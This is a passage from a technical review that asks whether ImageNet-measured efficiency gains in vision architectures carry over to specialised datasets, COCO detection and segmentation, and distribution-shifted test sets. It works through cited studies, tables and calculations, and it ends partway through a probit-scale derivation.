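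| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detecting skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnosing crop disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classifying land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On four of the six datasets, architectures newer than VGG brought little or no improvement. Every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5% on EuroSAT, which left little room for improvement. The eye-disease task is more informative because it did leave room. Its score measures agreement with clinicians' grades, with 1 as perfect agreement. A ResNet-50 reached 0.896 on the competition's hidden test images after the researchers enlarged the input images, added training photographs and used stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The much deeper ResNet-152 reached only 0.890 with the same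 changes. The best single model in the winning entry used Inception-ResNet v2, an architecture that was no longer new, and scored 0.927.

Better augmentation is also algorithmic progress. Changes to colour and geometry alone added about 0.03 on this task, more than newer architectures did. Comparing architectures on ImageNet can miss such improvements, so it can understate progress on a practical task as well as overstate it. Techniques that improve ImageNet accuracy also don't reliably improve results on other datasets. Fang and colleagues tested two augmentation methods, AugMix and RandAugment, in pretraining. Both raised ImageNet accuracy, but only RandAugment improved the downstream results.

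Efficiency can improve even when the line in such a plot is flat. In the cassava competition, the winning team's MobileNet scored 89.4% and its EfficientNet-B4 scored 89.5%. MobileNet is a small network designed to run with little compute, so nearly matching the larger network's score can be a real gain in efficiency. The correlation between accuracies misses this gain because it doesn't account for compute.

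In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) found an even weaker relationship in medicine. They tested 16 networks, with and without ImageNet pretraining, on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They scored each network by its average AUC over six findings, such as fluid around the lungs. AUC is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding above a randomly chosen one without it. The rank correlation between this score and ImageNet accuracy was 0.06 with pretraining and 0.08 without.

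The figure for pretrained networks is hard to interpret because their scores all lie between 0.853 and 0.866, each with a margin of error of around 0.013 either way, so no ranking of them could be reliable. Without pretraining, the networks did differ. Inception v3 scored 0.866 and MobileNet v2 scored 0.814, a difference well outside the margin of error. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which networks would do well. The number of weights was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

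Ke and colleagues also noticed that architectures found by automated search, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, tended to do worse than older hand-designed ones. They suggest that the search had fitted the designs too closely to ImageNet. This matters here because EfficientNet-b0 is the end point of the 16-month trend. With pretraining, the evidence that EfficientNet-b0 does worse is weak. It and ResNet-50 both score 0.859, and it has 4.0 million weights to ResNet-50's 25.6 million, so it still appears to be more efficient.

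Without pretraining, EfficientNet-b0 scored about 0.836 and ResNet-101 about 0.850. Even this 0.014 gap would be difficult to close with a larger network, since moving from EfficientNet-b0 to the larger b3 added only 0.003. This combination of a shallow slope and a negative offset can cancel a large efficiency gain. However, the experiment isn't a fair test of final performance, because every network trained for just three epochs with the same learning rate. EfficientNet-b0 might have caught up with more training or better settings.

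### Reconciling the results

The table compares the main results. Tuggener et al. and Ke et al. report rank correlations, while the other numbers measure how closely the points follow a straight line. The two measures are similar enough for a rough comparison.

| Study | Networks | Target images | Training on the target | Correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 | 12 web datasets, averaged | Fine-tuned | 0.96 |
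| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 | 12 web datasets, averaged | From scratch | 0.55 |
| Salaudeen and Hardt | 6 | ImageNot | From scratch | Identical ranking |
| Tuggener and colleagues | 500 | 8 datasets, separately | From scratch | −0.44 to 0.97 |
| Fang and colleagues | Those above 70%, out of 19 | 6 practical datasets, separately | Fine-tuned | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| Ke and colleagues | 16 | Chest X-rays | Fine-tuned | 0.06 |
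| Ke and colleagues | 16 | Chest X-rays | From scratch | 0.08 |

The two studies that fine-tuned networks on several datasets disagree most sharply. The disagreement isn't explained by leaving out the networks below 70% accuracy, which narrows the range of accuracies and so tends to weaken any correlation. The networks in the earlier study ranged only from 71.6% to 80.8%, and the correlation there was still 0.96. Dataset size doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the practical datasets have between 2,930 and 46,372 training images, much like the web datasets.

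Fang and colleagues checked their procedure by repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10, a web dataset with ten classes. They found the strong correlation again, so neither their fine-tuning method nor a small number of classes can fully explain its absence on the practical datasets. They conclude that the source of the images matters. ImageNet and the 12 web datasets contain the sort of pictures people post online, and the practical datasets are further from ImageNet on a statistical measure of the distance between sets of images.

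This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the differences among the six practical datasets. The slope is only 0.02 for cassava leaves, even though the images are ordinary colour photographs. The steepest slope, 0.29, is for microscope images of fluorescent proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet. Part of the contrast with the web datasets must also be statistical, because averaging over 12 datasets removes a lot of noise, whereas the eye-disease result comes from 732 evaluation images in a single dataset.

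The web explanation also fails for networks trained from scratch. In the study of 500 networks, the insect photographs show specimens from the Natural History Museum in London rather than images from a web search, yet they have the highest correlation with ImageNet of all eight datasets. CIFAR-10, which does come from the web, has a slightly negative correlation. For these networks, the number of classes predicts the correlation better than the source of the images does.

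CIFAR-10 therefore gives opposite results in different studies, and pretraining doesn't fully explain the difference. When Tuggener and colleagues started their networks from ImageNet weights, the correlations rose a lot for natural scenes but changed little for CIFAR-10. The choice of networks probably explains the rest. Their 500 designs all need about the same compute, whereas the networks in the fine-tuning studies differ greatly in size, and larger networks tend to do better on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Some of the agreement between datasets in those studies may therefore reflect the benefit of size, which an efficiency figure is supposed to exclude, rather than better methods.

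Dataset size helps explain the from-scratch results, since the correlation on web datasets rose from 0.29 to 0.86 with more training images. But size isn't enough on its own, because the chest X-ray dataset is by far the largest of the specialised datasets and shows no relationship. On this evidence, it's reasonable to expect gains from better architectures to carry over to large datasets of everyday photographs with many classes. For a specialised task with few classes, one would need to test the architectures on that task.

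The practical datasets have something in common that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. For each dataset, Fang and colleagues tested whether a network's average score on the other five improved on a prediction of its score on that dataset from ImageNet accuracy alone. It did for every dataset except EuroSAT, where scores are close to the maximum. Success on medical and agricultural images thus seems to depend partly on an ability that has little effect on ImageNet scores, so a single line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on all other datasets is too simple.

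### Recent models on ecological images

The networks in these studies date from 2022 or earlier. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 more recent checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) on nine ecology tasks totalling 3.1 million images. The tasks include naming plants from pressed specimens, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying animal behaviour in drone video. He fitted a simple classifier to each model's frozen features. Most tasks use a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

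ImageNet accuracy explains only 34% of the variation in average BioBench scores. The rank correlation between the two is 0.55, and it falls to 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet. The 0.42 figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few models (95% interval 0.15 to 0.65). Elsewhere in the paper, Stevens reports a fall from 0.82 to 0.55 for what appears to be the same comparison. Both versions show a weaker correlation among the better models, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

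Stevens converts the correlations into the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench. He gets 22% overall and 30% above 75% accuracy. His formula, ½(1 − ρ), would be exact with Kendall's τ in place of Spearman's ρ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, these shares add up to 1, so the share in opposite orders is ½(1 − τ). Spearman's ρ depends on how far apart the ranks are and has no such fixed relation to the number of reversed pairs. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the reported correlations imply higher error rates, about 31% and 36%.

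The correlation may be weak partly because of the choice of checkpoints and tasks, rather than because the images are ecological. Stevens used frozen features from the 46 checkpoints, which came from developers with very different training methods. The same combination gave a correlation of only 0.37 on ordinary web datasets before Kornblith and colleagues retrained their networks uniformly. A few tasks are also too hard to separate the models. On plankton, the best checkpoint of each model family scores between 2.1 and 4.2 out of 100, and random guessing scores 2.1.

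The models also learned from different data, and most had web-scale pretraining. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet but average 41.7 and 36.9 on BioBench, respectively. BioCLIP 2, a model for biological images, also averages 41.7 on BioBench but scores 80.0% on ImageNet. BioBench is therefore good evidence that the ImageNet score has become a poor way to choose a model for ecological work. It is much weaker evidence about the efficiency of training from scratch, where every method learns from the same images. A test of that efficiency would retrain the architectures on one common set of images and record how much compute each needs to reach a given score on the ecological tasks.

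## Transfer to object detection and segmentation

The tasks discussed so far involve naming what an image shows. An object detector must also draw a box around every object of a known class. An instance segmenter outlines each object pixel by pixel, and a semantic segmenter assigns a class to every pixel without separating neighbouring objects of the same class. Most of these systems contain a backbone first trained on ImageNet, but they also have other components, and the ImageNet training accounts for only part of the computation needed to train the whole system.

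### How the tasks are scored

Most of the evidence comes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Its standard split has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images, with 80 classes and about seven labelled objects per image.

Scoring starts with the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 8,000 pixels and the combined area is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.75.

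A detector also gives each box a confidence. To compute average precision (AP) for one class, the scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the average of the precision over all levels of recall, so a detector loses points for missed objects and for confident mistakes. COCO's main score averages AP over 80 classes and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and researchers usually quote it on a scale from 0 to 100. For instance segmentation, the same calculation uses outlines, or masks, instead of boxes.

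Semantic segmentation assigns a class to each pixel without separating individual objects. Its usual score is the mean IoU. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mean IoU is the average over the classes.

All of these scores depend on how accurately a model locates objects. A detector whose backbone recognises every object can still score poorly on COCO if its boxes are loose, and ImageNet accuracy does not measure how well boxes fit.

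### Where the compute goes

To turn a classifier into a detector, developers remove its final classification layer and keep the rest as a backbone, which produces maps of features for each position in the image. Mask R-CNN, a widely used design, adds a feature pyramid, which combines maps of different resolutions so that the detector can find both large and small objects; a proposal network, which suggests regions that may contain an object; and heads, which classify each region, adjust its box and draw a mask. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) used a more elaborate version, Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has 82 million weights when its backbone is a ResNet-50. The complete ResNet-50 classifier has only 25.6 million, so more than two-thirds of the detector's weights lie outside the backbone.

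Detectors also work at much higher resolution, because small objects disappear when the image shrinks. Typically, ImageNet classifiers process 224 × 224 pixels, while COCO detectors process about 800 × 1,333, or 21 times as many. The number of operations in a convolutional backbone grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so the backbone needs about as many operations for one detection image as for 21 classification images, and the detector's extra modules add more.

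*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) used this kind of count to compare training schedules. The table gives the numbers that follow from its assumptions.

| | Pretraining on ImageNet | Fine-tuning on COCO | Training from scratch on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 24 | 72 |
| Images processed (millions) | 128 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Pixels processed (trillions) | 6.4 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

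Fine-tuning on COCO accounts for about a third of the pixels processed in training, a measure closer to compute than the number of images, of which its share is negligible. This limits how much a more efficient classifier can save. Most of EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold gain came from needing fewer epochs. If the detector's own schedule stays at 24 epochs, only the 2-fold saving in operations per image applies to fine-tuning. Applying the 44-fold gain to the pretraining in the table and the 2-fold gain to the fine-tuning reduces the total by a factor of 5.7. If the extra modules need as much compute per image as the old backbone did and don't become more efficient, the factor falls to 2.7. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, these factors correspond to halving times of about 33 months and almost five years, instead of 16 months.

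This example uses borrowed proportions for illustration, since nobody trained an AlexNet detector on this schedule. It assumes that the new backbone supports an equally good detector and that the detection schedule stays the same length. If better architectures also learn faster on COCO, the true gain would be larger.

### Training detectors from scratch on COCO

Researchers did not know whether detectors needed pretraining at all until He and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN on COCO from random weights. They kept the architecture and almost all the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for pretrained backbones, but they trained for longer and replaced batch normalization, one of the sources of the 44-fold gain. Batch normalization relies on averages over the images that a processor handles together. Full-size detection images take up so much memory that each processor in these experiments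 handled only two, which is too few for reliable averages. Pretrained detectors can avoid the problem by reusing averages from ImageNet, but a detector that starts from scratch has none, so He and colleagues used variants of batch normalization that work with few images per processor.

The table gives their AP on COCO for two backbones.

| Epochs | ResNet-50, scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained |
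|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 36 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 48 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 60 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 72 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

After 24 epochs, the usual length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detectors led by about 3.5 points, but by 72 epochs the lead was gone. It also disappeared with a backbone that needs about four times as many operations as ResNet-101 (50.9 from scratch, 50.3 with pretraining) and, more slowly, with the older VGG-16. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, which requires tighter boxes, detectors trained from scratch led by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ResNet-101. When the task was locating body joints, the detector trained from scratch caught up within the usual 24 epochs. He and colleagues suggest that ImageNet labels carry little information about location, so the detector has to learn this from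 COCO with or without pretraining.

On a dataset of this size, pretraining saves time but doesn't raise the final score. How much time it saves depends on the target score. With ResNet-101, a pretrained detector reaches 41.8 after 24 epochs and one trained from scratch reaches it after 48, a 2-fold saving. No pretrained ResNet-101 detector in the table reaches 42.7, so there is no saving at that target. Both results are far below the 17-fold saving in training steps that Kornblith and colleagues measured on small classification datasets.

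The 2-fold saving also leaves out the compute used for pretraining. Measured in pixels processed, reaching 41.8 takes 9.4 trillion with pretraining included and 6.0 trillion from scratch, so pretraining a backbone for a single detector uses more compute than it saves. Pretraining reduces the total once three or more detectors share the same backbone, or fewer if the extra modules increase the compute per detection image. Most developers download a backbone that someone else has trained, so they do get the saving. But someone estimating the total compute behind a given level of detection performance would have to decide how to divide the backbone's pretraining compute among its users.

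The result changes when labelled data are scarce. "Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" repeated the comparison on subsets of COCO, with settings tuned for the pretrained detector.

| COCO training images | AP, pretrained | AP, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,287 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images, training from scratch still matches pretraining, although it takes 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. It stops matching pretraining somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. With 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch fits its training data as well as the pretrained one does but fails on new images. A search for better training settings raised its score only to 5.4.

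PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, is an apparent exception to this pattern. It has 15,000 training images, yet the detector trained from scratch scored 77.6 on the dataset's own metric after eight times as many steps as the pretrained one, which scored 82.7. He and colleagues suspect that the number of objects matters more than the number of images, and the object counts support this. COCO has about seven objects per image, so its breakdown point lies between about 25,000 and 70,000 labelled objects. PASCAL VOC has about 2.3 objects per image, or 35,000 in total, which falls inside that range.

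Below the breakdown point, the value of pretraining can't be expressed as a compute saving, because no amount of extra training from scratch reaches the same score. Above it, the ImageNet efficiency figures describe a stage of training that a developer could skip. For large detection datasets, how quickly an architecture learns from the detection images themselves matters more, and training on ImageNet doesn't measure that.

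### Improvements made inside detection

Researchers have also improved detectors without changing the backbone. The largest detector that He and colleagues trained allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of improvement. Replacing ResNet-101 with the backbone that needs four times as many operations raised AP from 45.0 to 46.4. Refining each box in several stages then raised it to 48.6, and combining predictions from several rescaled copies of each test image raised it to 50.9. The last change requires extra compute when the detector is used, not when it is trained. The two changes outside the backbone would not affect an ImageNet score, yet they account for 4.5 of the 5.9 points gained.

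*Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) describes a way to reduce training time without using ImageNet. The whole detector is trained on COCO twice, first on small images of 448 × 448 pixels and then on full-size ones. The small images have about a fifth as many pixels, so the first stage takes less compute, and each graphics processor can handle eight images at once, which is enough for ordinary batch normalization. All the detectors in the table have a ResNet-50 backbone, and the times are for a machine with eight graphics processors.

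| Training method | AP | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 72 epochs, synchronised batch normalization | 39.6 | 3.84 |
| From scratch, 72 epochs, group normalization | 41.1 | 2.35 |
| Small images for 12 epochs, then full size for 12 | 40.0 | 1.26 |
| Small images for 36 epochs, then full size for 12 | 41.5 | 1.52 |

At roughly equal scores, the first kind of training from scratch takes 3.0 times as long as the two-stage method, and the second takes 1.5 times as long. These ratios are approximate because another table in the paper gives 1.76 days for the 41.5 result, and the paper lists a longer time for 24 epochs on small images than for 36.

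Li and colleagues also claim a much larger saving over ImageNet pretraining, which they say takes 9.05 days. That would make their first stage more than 11 times faster, but the nine days look too high. Fine-tuning for 24 epochs took 0.98 days on the same machine, and by the pixel counts above, ImageNet pretraining is only about twice as much work. If pretraining took two days instead of nine, a pretrained detector would take about three days in total, and the saving would be between 2- and 3-fold.

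They also cite Montage pretraining, an earlier method that pretrains on objects cut out of the detection dataset. It reduced pretraining time from 6.80 to 1.73 days, a factor of 3.9, while AP rose from 37.3 to 37.5. Both times come from the same earlier paper, so this comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful nine-day figure.

Small choices in the training recipe can matter as much as the backbone. After the small-image stage, Li and colleagues' detector scored 40.4 when they froze all of the batch normalization settings and 37.8 when they froze only some. This 2.6-point difference is about twice the gap between the best pretrained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 detectors in He and colleagues' experiments. For a detector pretrained on ImageNet, however, freezing all of the settings lowered the score by half a point. As with label smoothing in classification, a technique can help or hurt depending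 on how the developer trained the backbone.

### How detection scores grow with compute

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* compares how quickly compute grows with performance in image classification and object detection. Thompson and his co-authors collected results from published papers and estimated each model's "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. They defined performance as one divided by the error rate, with the error on COCO being 100 minus the AP, and fitted a power law to each benchmark. In their fits, compute grows as about the 14th power of performance on ImageNet and about the 50th power on COCO.

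A one-point gain takes a fairly similar increase in compute on ImageNet and COCO, despite the difference in exponents. These exponents imply that cutting the error by a tenth takes about 4 times more compute on ImageNet and about 190 times more on COCO. But detection errors are much larger to begin with, so one point is a smaller share of them. Raising ImageNet accuracy from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of the error and takes about 2.1 times more compute. Raising COCO AP from 50 to 51 removes only a fiftieth and takes about 2.7 times more.

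The exponents are also imprecise. The ImageNet fit uses 13 models and the COCO fit uses 33. The published coefficients imply 95% intervals of very roughly 8 to 53 for ImageNet and 32 to 117 for COCO. Because these intervals overlap, the fits are at most weak evidence that detection scales worse.

A difference of one or two points of AP can represent a large difference in compute. If a new backbone scores slightly lower on COCO than expected from its ImageNet results, it may need several times more training to make up the difference. A negative offset had the same effect in the simple model of downstream gains.

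These exponents describe how much compute a better score has required, not how fast methods have improved. Separating the two requires including the publication date in the regression. Thompson and his co-authors did this for ImageNet, measuring compute by the operations in a single pass through the network instead of the hardware burden. They found that three years of better methods improved scores about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so the compute needed for a given score halved about every 11 months. Their COCO regression has no such time trend.

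None of the detection studies discussed here provides a counterpart to the 44-fold figure either. He and colleagues compared two ways of training the same detectors, and Li and colleagues compared training methods for a single backbone. To produce a counterpart, researchers would have to take the AP of an early COCO detector, train its successors until they reached that score, and count all the compute, including any pretraining. The 1.5- to 4-fold savings reported above are for individual techniques, and they can't be converted into an annual rate without knowing which other techniques came in between and whether their gains multiply.

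### Better backbones and better detectors

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether backbones that do well on one task also do well on others. In more than 1,500 training runs, they compared publicly available backbones on classification, detection, segmentation and image retrieval. The rank correlation between two tasks was typically above 0.8, and they conclude that good backbones tend to be good at everything.

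That correlation supports the ImageNet figures less than it seems to, because the classification score isn't ImageNet accuracy but a combination of results from six datasets and several ways of adapting the backbone. Some of the agreement may also come from differences in backbone size, as in the earlier fine-tuning studies, and some may come from differences in the amount of pretraining data.

Their detailed results allow a narrower comparison of backbones that learned only from ImageNet's labels. The table includes plain vision transformers (ViT), SwinV2 (a transformer that works within small windows of the image), and ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network). The last three columns give AP on COCO after 36 epochs with the whole detector fine-tuned, with the backbone frozen, and with everything trained from scratch.

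| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned | Frozen | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 78.8 | 48.2 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| ViT-Base | 79.2 | 49.4 | 34.1 | 46.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| SwinV2-Tiny | 81.8 | 50.2 | 36.9 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9 | 47.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.1 | 49.9 | 44.4 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.9 | 51.7 | 44.8 | 48.3 |

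The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.96 for frozen backbones, 0.75 for training from scratch and 0.54 for fine-tuning. With only seven backbones, the last two could be due to chance. The transformers account for most of the difference between the columns. They work poorly in a detector when frozen, but gain far more from fine-tuning than the convolutional networks do. ViT-Base is 2.8 points behind ResNet-101 on ImageNet but 1.7 points ahead on COCO after fine-tuning. If the COCO exponent of 50 is about right, those 1.7 points correspond to roughly five times the compute.

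Differences in training may explain part of this reversal. Goldblum and colleagues gave the plain transformers square images and stronger random rescaling, because these models perform badly in detection without special treatment. The from-scratch column also favours architectures that learn quickly, since its models trained for 36 epochs, half of what He and colleagues needed for ResNet-50 to catch up.

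Some architectural progress carries over to detection. Detectors with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny backbones have similar numbers of weights, 82 and 86 million. ConvNeXt-Tiny is 1.7 points better on ImageNet, 3.3 points better on COCO with fine-tuning, and 6.2 points better on COCO when trained from scratch. Judging by the ImageNet scores alone would have underestimated the improvement in detection.

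The comparison of very small backbones is less favourable. EfficientNet-B0, the network at the end of the 16-month trend, ranked first of three for classification and retrieval. For detection and segmentation, it ranked behind ResNet-18, a small member of the older ResNet family. Networks designed by automated search also tended to do worse than older ones on chest X-rays. Goldblum and colleagues give only the ranks, so the gap between the two networks could be tiny. ResNet-18 also needs several times as many operations per image, so EfficientNet-B0 could still be the more efficient of the two. But someone who chose among the three by ImageNet accuracy would not have got the best one for detection.

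ImageNet accuracy predicts COCO scores less well when the architecture stays the same and only the pretraining changes. Goldblum and colleagues tested ViT-Base with five kinds of pretraining. CLIP, which learns from captions, reached 85.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, six points more than supervised training on ImageNet, but its COCO score was only 0.6 points higher. DINO and MAE, which both learn from unlabelled ImageNet images, tied at 83.4% on ImageNet, but MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, scored 51.3 on COCO and DINO scored 49.5. With the backbone frozen, CLIP had the lowest COCO score of the five, 21.9 compared with 32.1 to 36.2 for the others, so its features evidently identify what is in an image better than where it is.

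### Dense features in recent backbones

Detection and segmentation depend on dense features, which describe each small patch of an image rather than the image as a whole. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's family of backbones trained mainly on unlabelled web images. They report that in models with more than about 300 million weights, dense features get worse as training continues, while whole-image features do not. They attribute this to a conflict between learning what an image shows overall and keeping the features of each patch accurate. They corrected it by adding a training phase, called Gram anchoring, that removes noise from the feature maps.

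This is a problem for any method of converting compute to downstream performance that assumes, as the simple model did, that more compute always helps. Extra compute made these large models' dense features worse until the researchers changed the method. An estimate of progress based on whole-image accuracy would not have captured either the decline or the improvement from the change.

DINOv3's largest model has 7 billion weights. Used as a frozen backbone, it supports a detector that scores 66.1 on COCO and a semantic segmenter that reaches a mean IoU of 63.0 on ADE20K. In Goldblum and colleagues' comparison, the best detector with a frozen backbone had scored 46.2 and the best fine-tuned one 52.9, although those backbones were far smaller and the detectors were built differently. Siméoni and colleagues say ImageNet accuracy has plateaued in recent years. DINOv3 performs about as well as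 models that learn from captions on whole-image tasks, but clearly better on dense tasks. Recent progress in detection and segmentation is therefore larger than ImageNet scores suggest.

The advantage does not extend to every kind of image. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same small ConvNeXt backbone on four datasets. One was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other was trained to imitate the large DINOv3 model (distillation).

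| Dataset | Task | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Severstal | Segmenting defects in steel surfaces | 5,332 |
| Rubber Rings | Segmenting defects in manufactured parts | 158 |
| RarePlanes | Outlining aircraft in aerial images | 4,474 |
| GDXray castings | Detecting defects in X-ray images of metal parts | 706 |

On the three datasets of ordinary colour images, DINOv3 had no clear advantage over ImageNet pretraining with a frozen backbone, but after full fine-tuning it learned faster and reached better final scores. On the X-ray images, ImageNet pretraining was better both with a frozen backbone and after fine-tuning. Since the architecture was the same, the difference must come from the pretraining. However, the X-ray result comes from a single dataset with one class of defect, and Gharbage and colleagues deliberately didn't tune the settings for each dataset, so either backbone might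 have done better with more tuning.

A detector trained from scratch on 10,000 COCO images could still match a pretrained one, but all four datasets have fewer images than that. For tasks of this size, pretraining probably raises the final score as well as saving time, and for X-rays of metal castings, the older method of training on ImageNet's labels was still the better starting point. Cheaper training on ImageNet lowers the cost of producing a pretrained backbone, but a manufacturer who downloads a finished one doesn't pay that cost.

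## Robustness to changed images

In most of the transfer studies, researchers retrained each network on images from the new task before scoring it. Users can't always do this. For example, a photo app receives unlabeled pictures from new cameras and places every day. Researchers therefore also test networks under distribution shift, by scoring them on different images of the classes they were trained on, usually with no further training. An efficiency gain holds under the shift if the newer network still needs proportionally less training compute to match the older network's score on the changed images.

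### What can change

| Kind of shift | Example | How the test images differ |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected test set | ImageNetV2 | New photographs from the same source, chosen by the same procedure |
| Renditions and sketches | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes; black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 |
| Unusual viewpoints | ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's |
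| Synthetic corruption | ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression, in 15 types at 5 strengths |
| New places or instruments | iWildCam, Camelyon17 | Wildlife photographs from cameras at new sites; tissue scans from a new hospital |

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone has altered them to test robustness. Of the examples in the table, only ImageNet-C is synthetic. The paper also uses ImageNet-A, whose makers collected photographs from Flickr and other sites and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

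The wildlife and tissue datasets have their own classes and training images, so a gain on ImageNet has to carry over to a new task before it can carry over to images from new cameras or hospitals.

### New photographs for the old test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, by repeating the process that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. They then scored more than 60 existing models on the new set. The table shows six of them, including Fisher vectors, a technique that predates the current wave of neural networks.

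| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

Every model lost at least ten points of top-1 accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% that won the 2013 contest, so Recht and colleagues equate the drop with about five years of progress.

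They considered three explanations for the drop. Chance is too small to explain it, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. The second explanation is that years of tuning against the same validation images had inflated the scores. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune. They lost slightly less than older ones, since each extra point on ImageNet brought an average of 1.11 points on ImageNetV2. This test would not detect a loss from tuning that affected all models equally.

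Recht and colleagues therefore favour the third explanation, that the new photographs are slightly harder. To check how much the choice of photographs matters, they built two more test sets from the same pool, using images that a larger share of the crowd workers had accepted as examples of their class. The average share was 73% for ImageNetV2, and accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original validation images. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower with a share of 85%, and 2.1 points higher with 93%. All the images were correctly labelled, so a detail of the selection procedure can move scores by 14 points. But the original validation images had an average share of only 71%, so worker agreement doesn't explain why ImageNetV2 is harder.

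The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 matters much less for estimating efficiency than for relying on the accuracy itself, because it lowers the scores of old and new networks alike. To match AlexNet, a network must reach 44.0% on ImageNetV2 instead of 56.5% on ImageNet, and a network that reaches one target should come very close to the other.

### Why the scores fall on a line

The relation is even more regular on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which that share of a normal distribution lies below the point. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Like log-odds, this scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

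The choice of scale affects how well a straight line predicts the Fisher vectors' accuracy on ImageNetV2, which is 24.1%. On raw percentages, the published line is 1.11 × (ImageNet accuracy) − 20.2, which predicts 18.8%, 5.3 points too low. A line on the probit scale through AlexNet and PNASNet alone predicts 25.3%, only 1.2 points too high, although the Fisher vectors are far less accurate than either network.

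Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² in a given test set. A network with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit undoes Φ, so the network's probit score is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. Writing this for an old test set (μ₁, σ₁) and a new one (μ₂, σ₂) and eliminating s gives:

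new probit score = u × (old probit score) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

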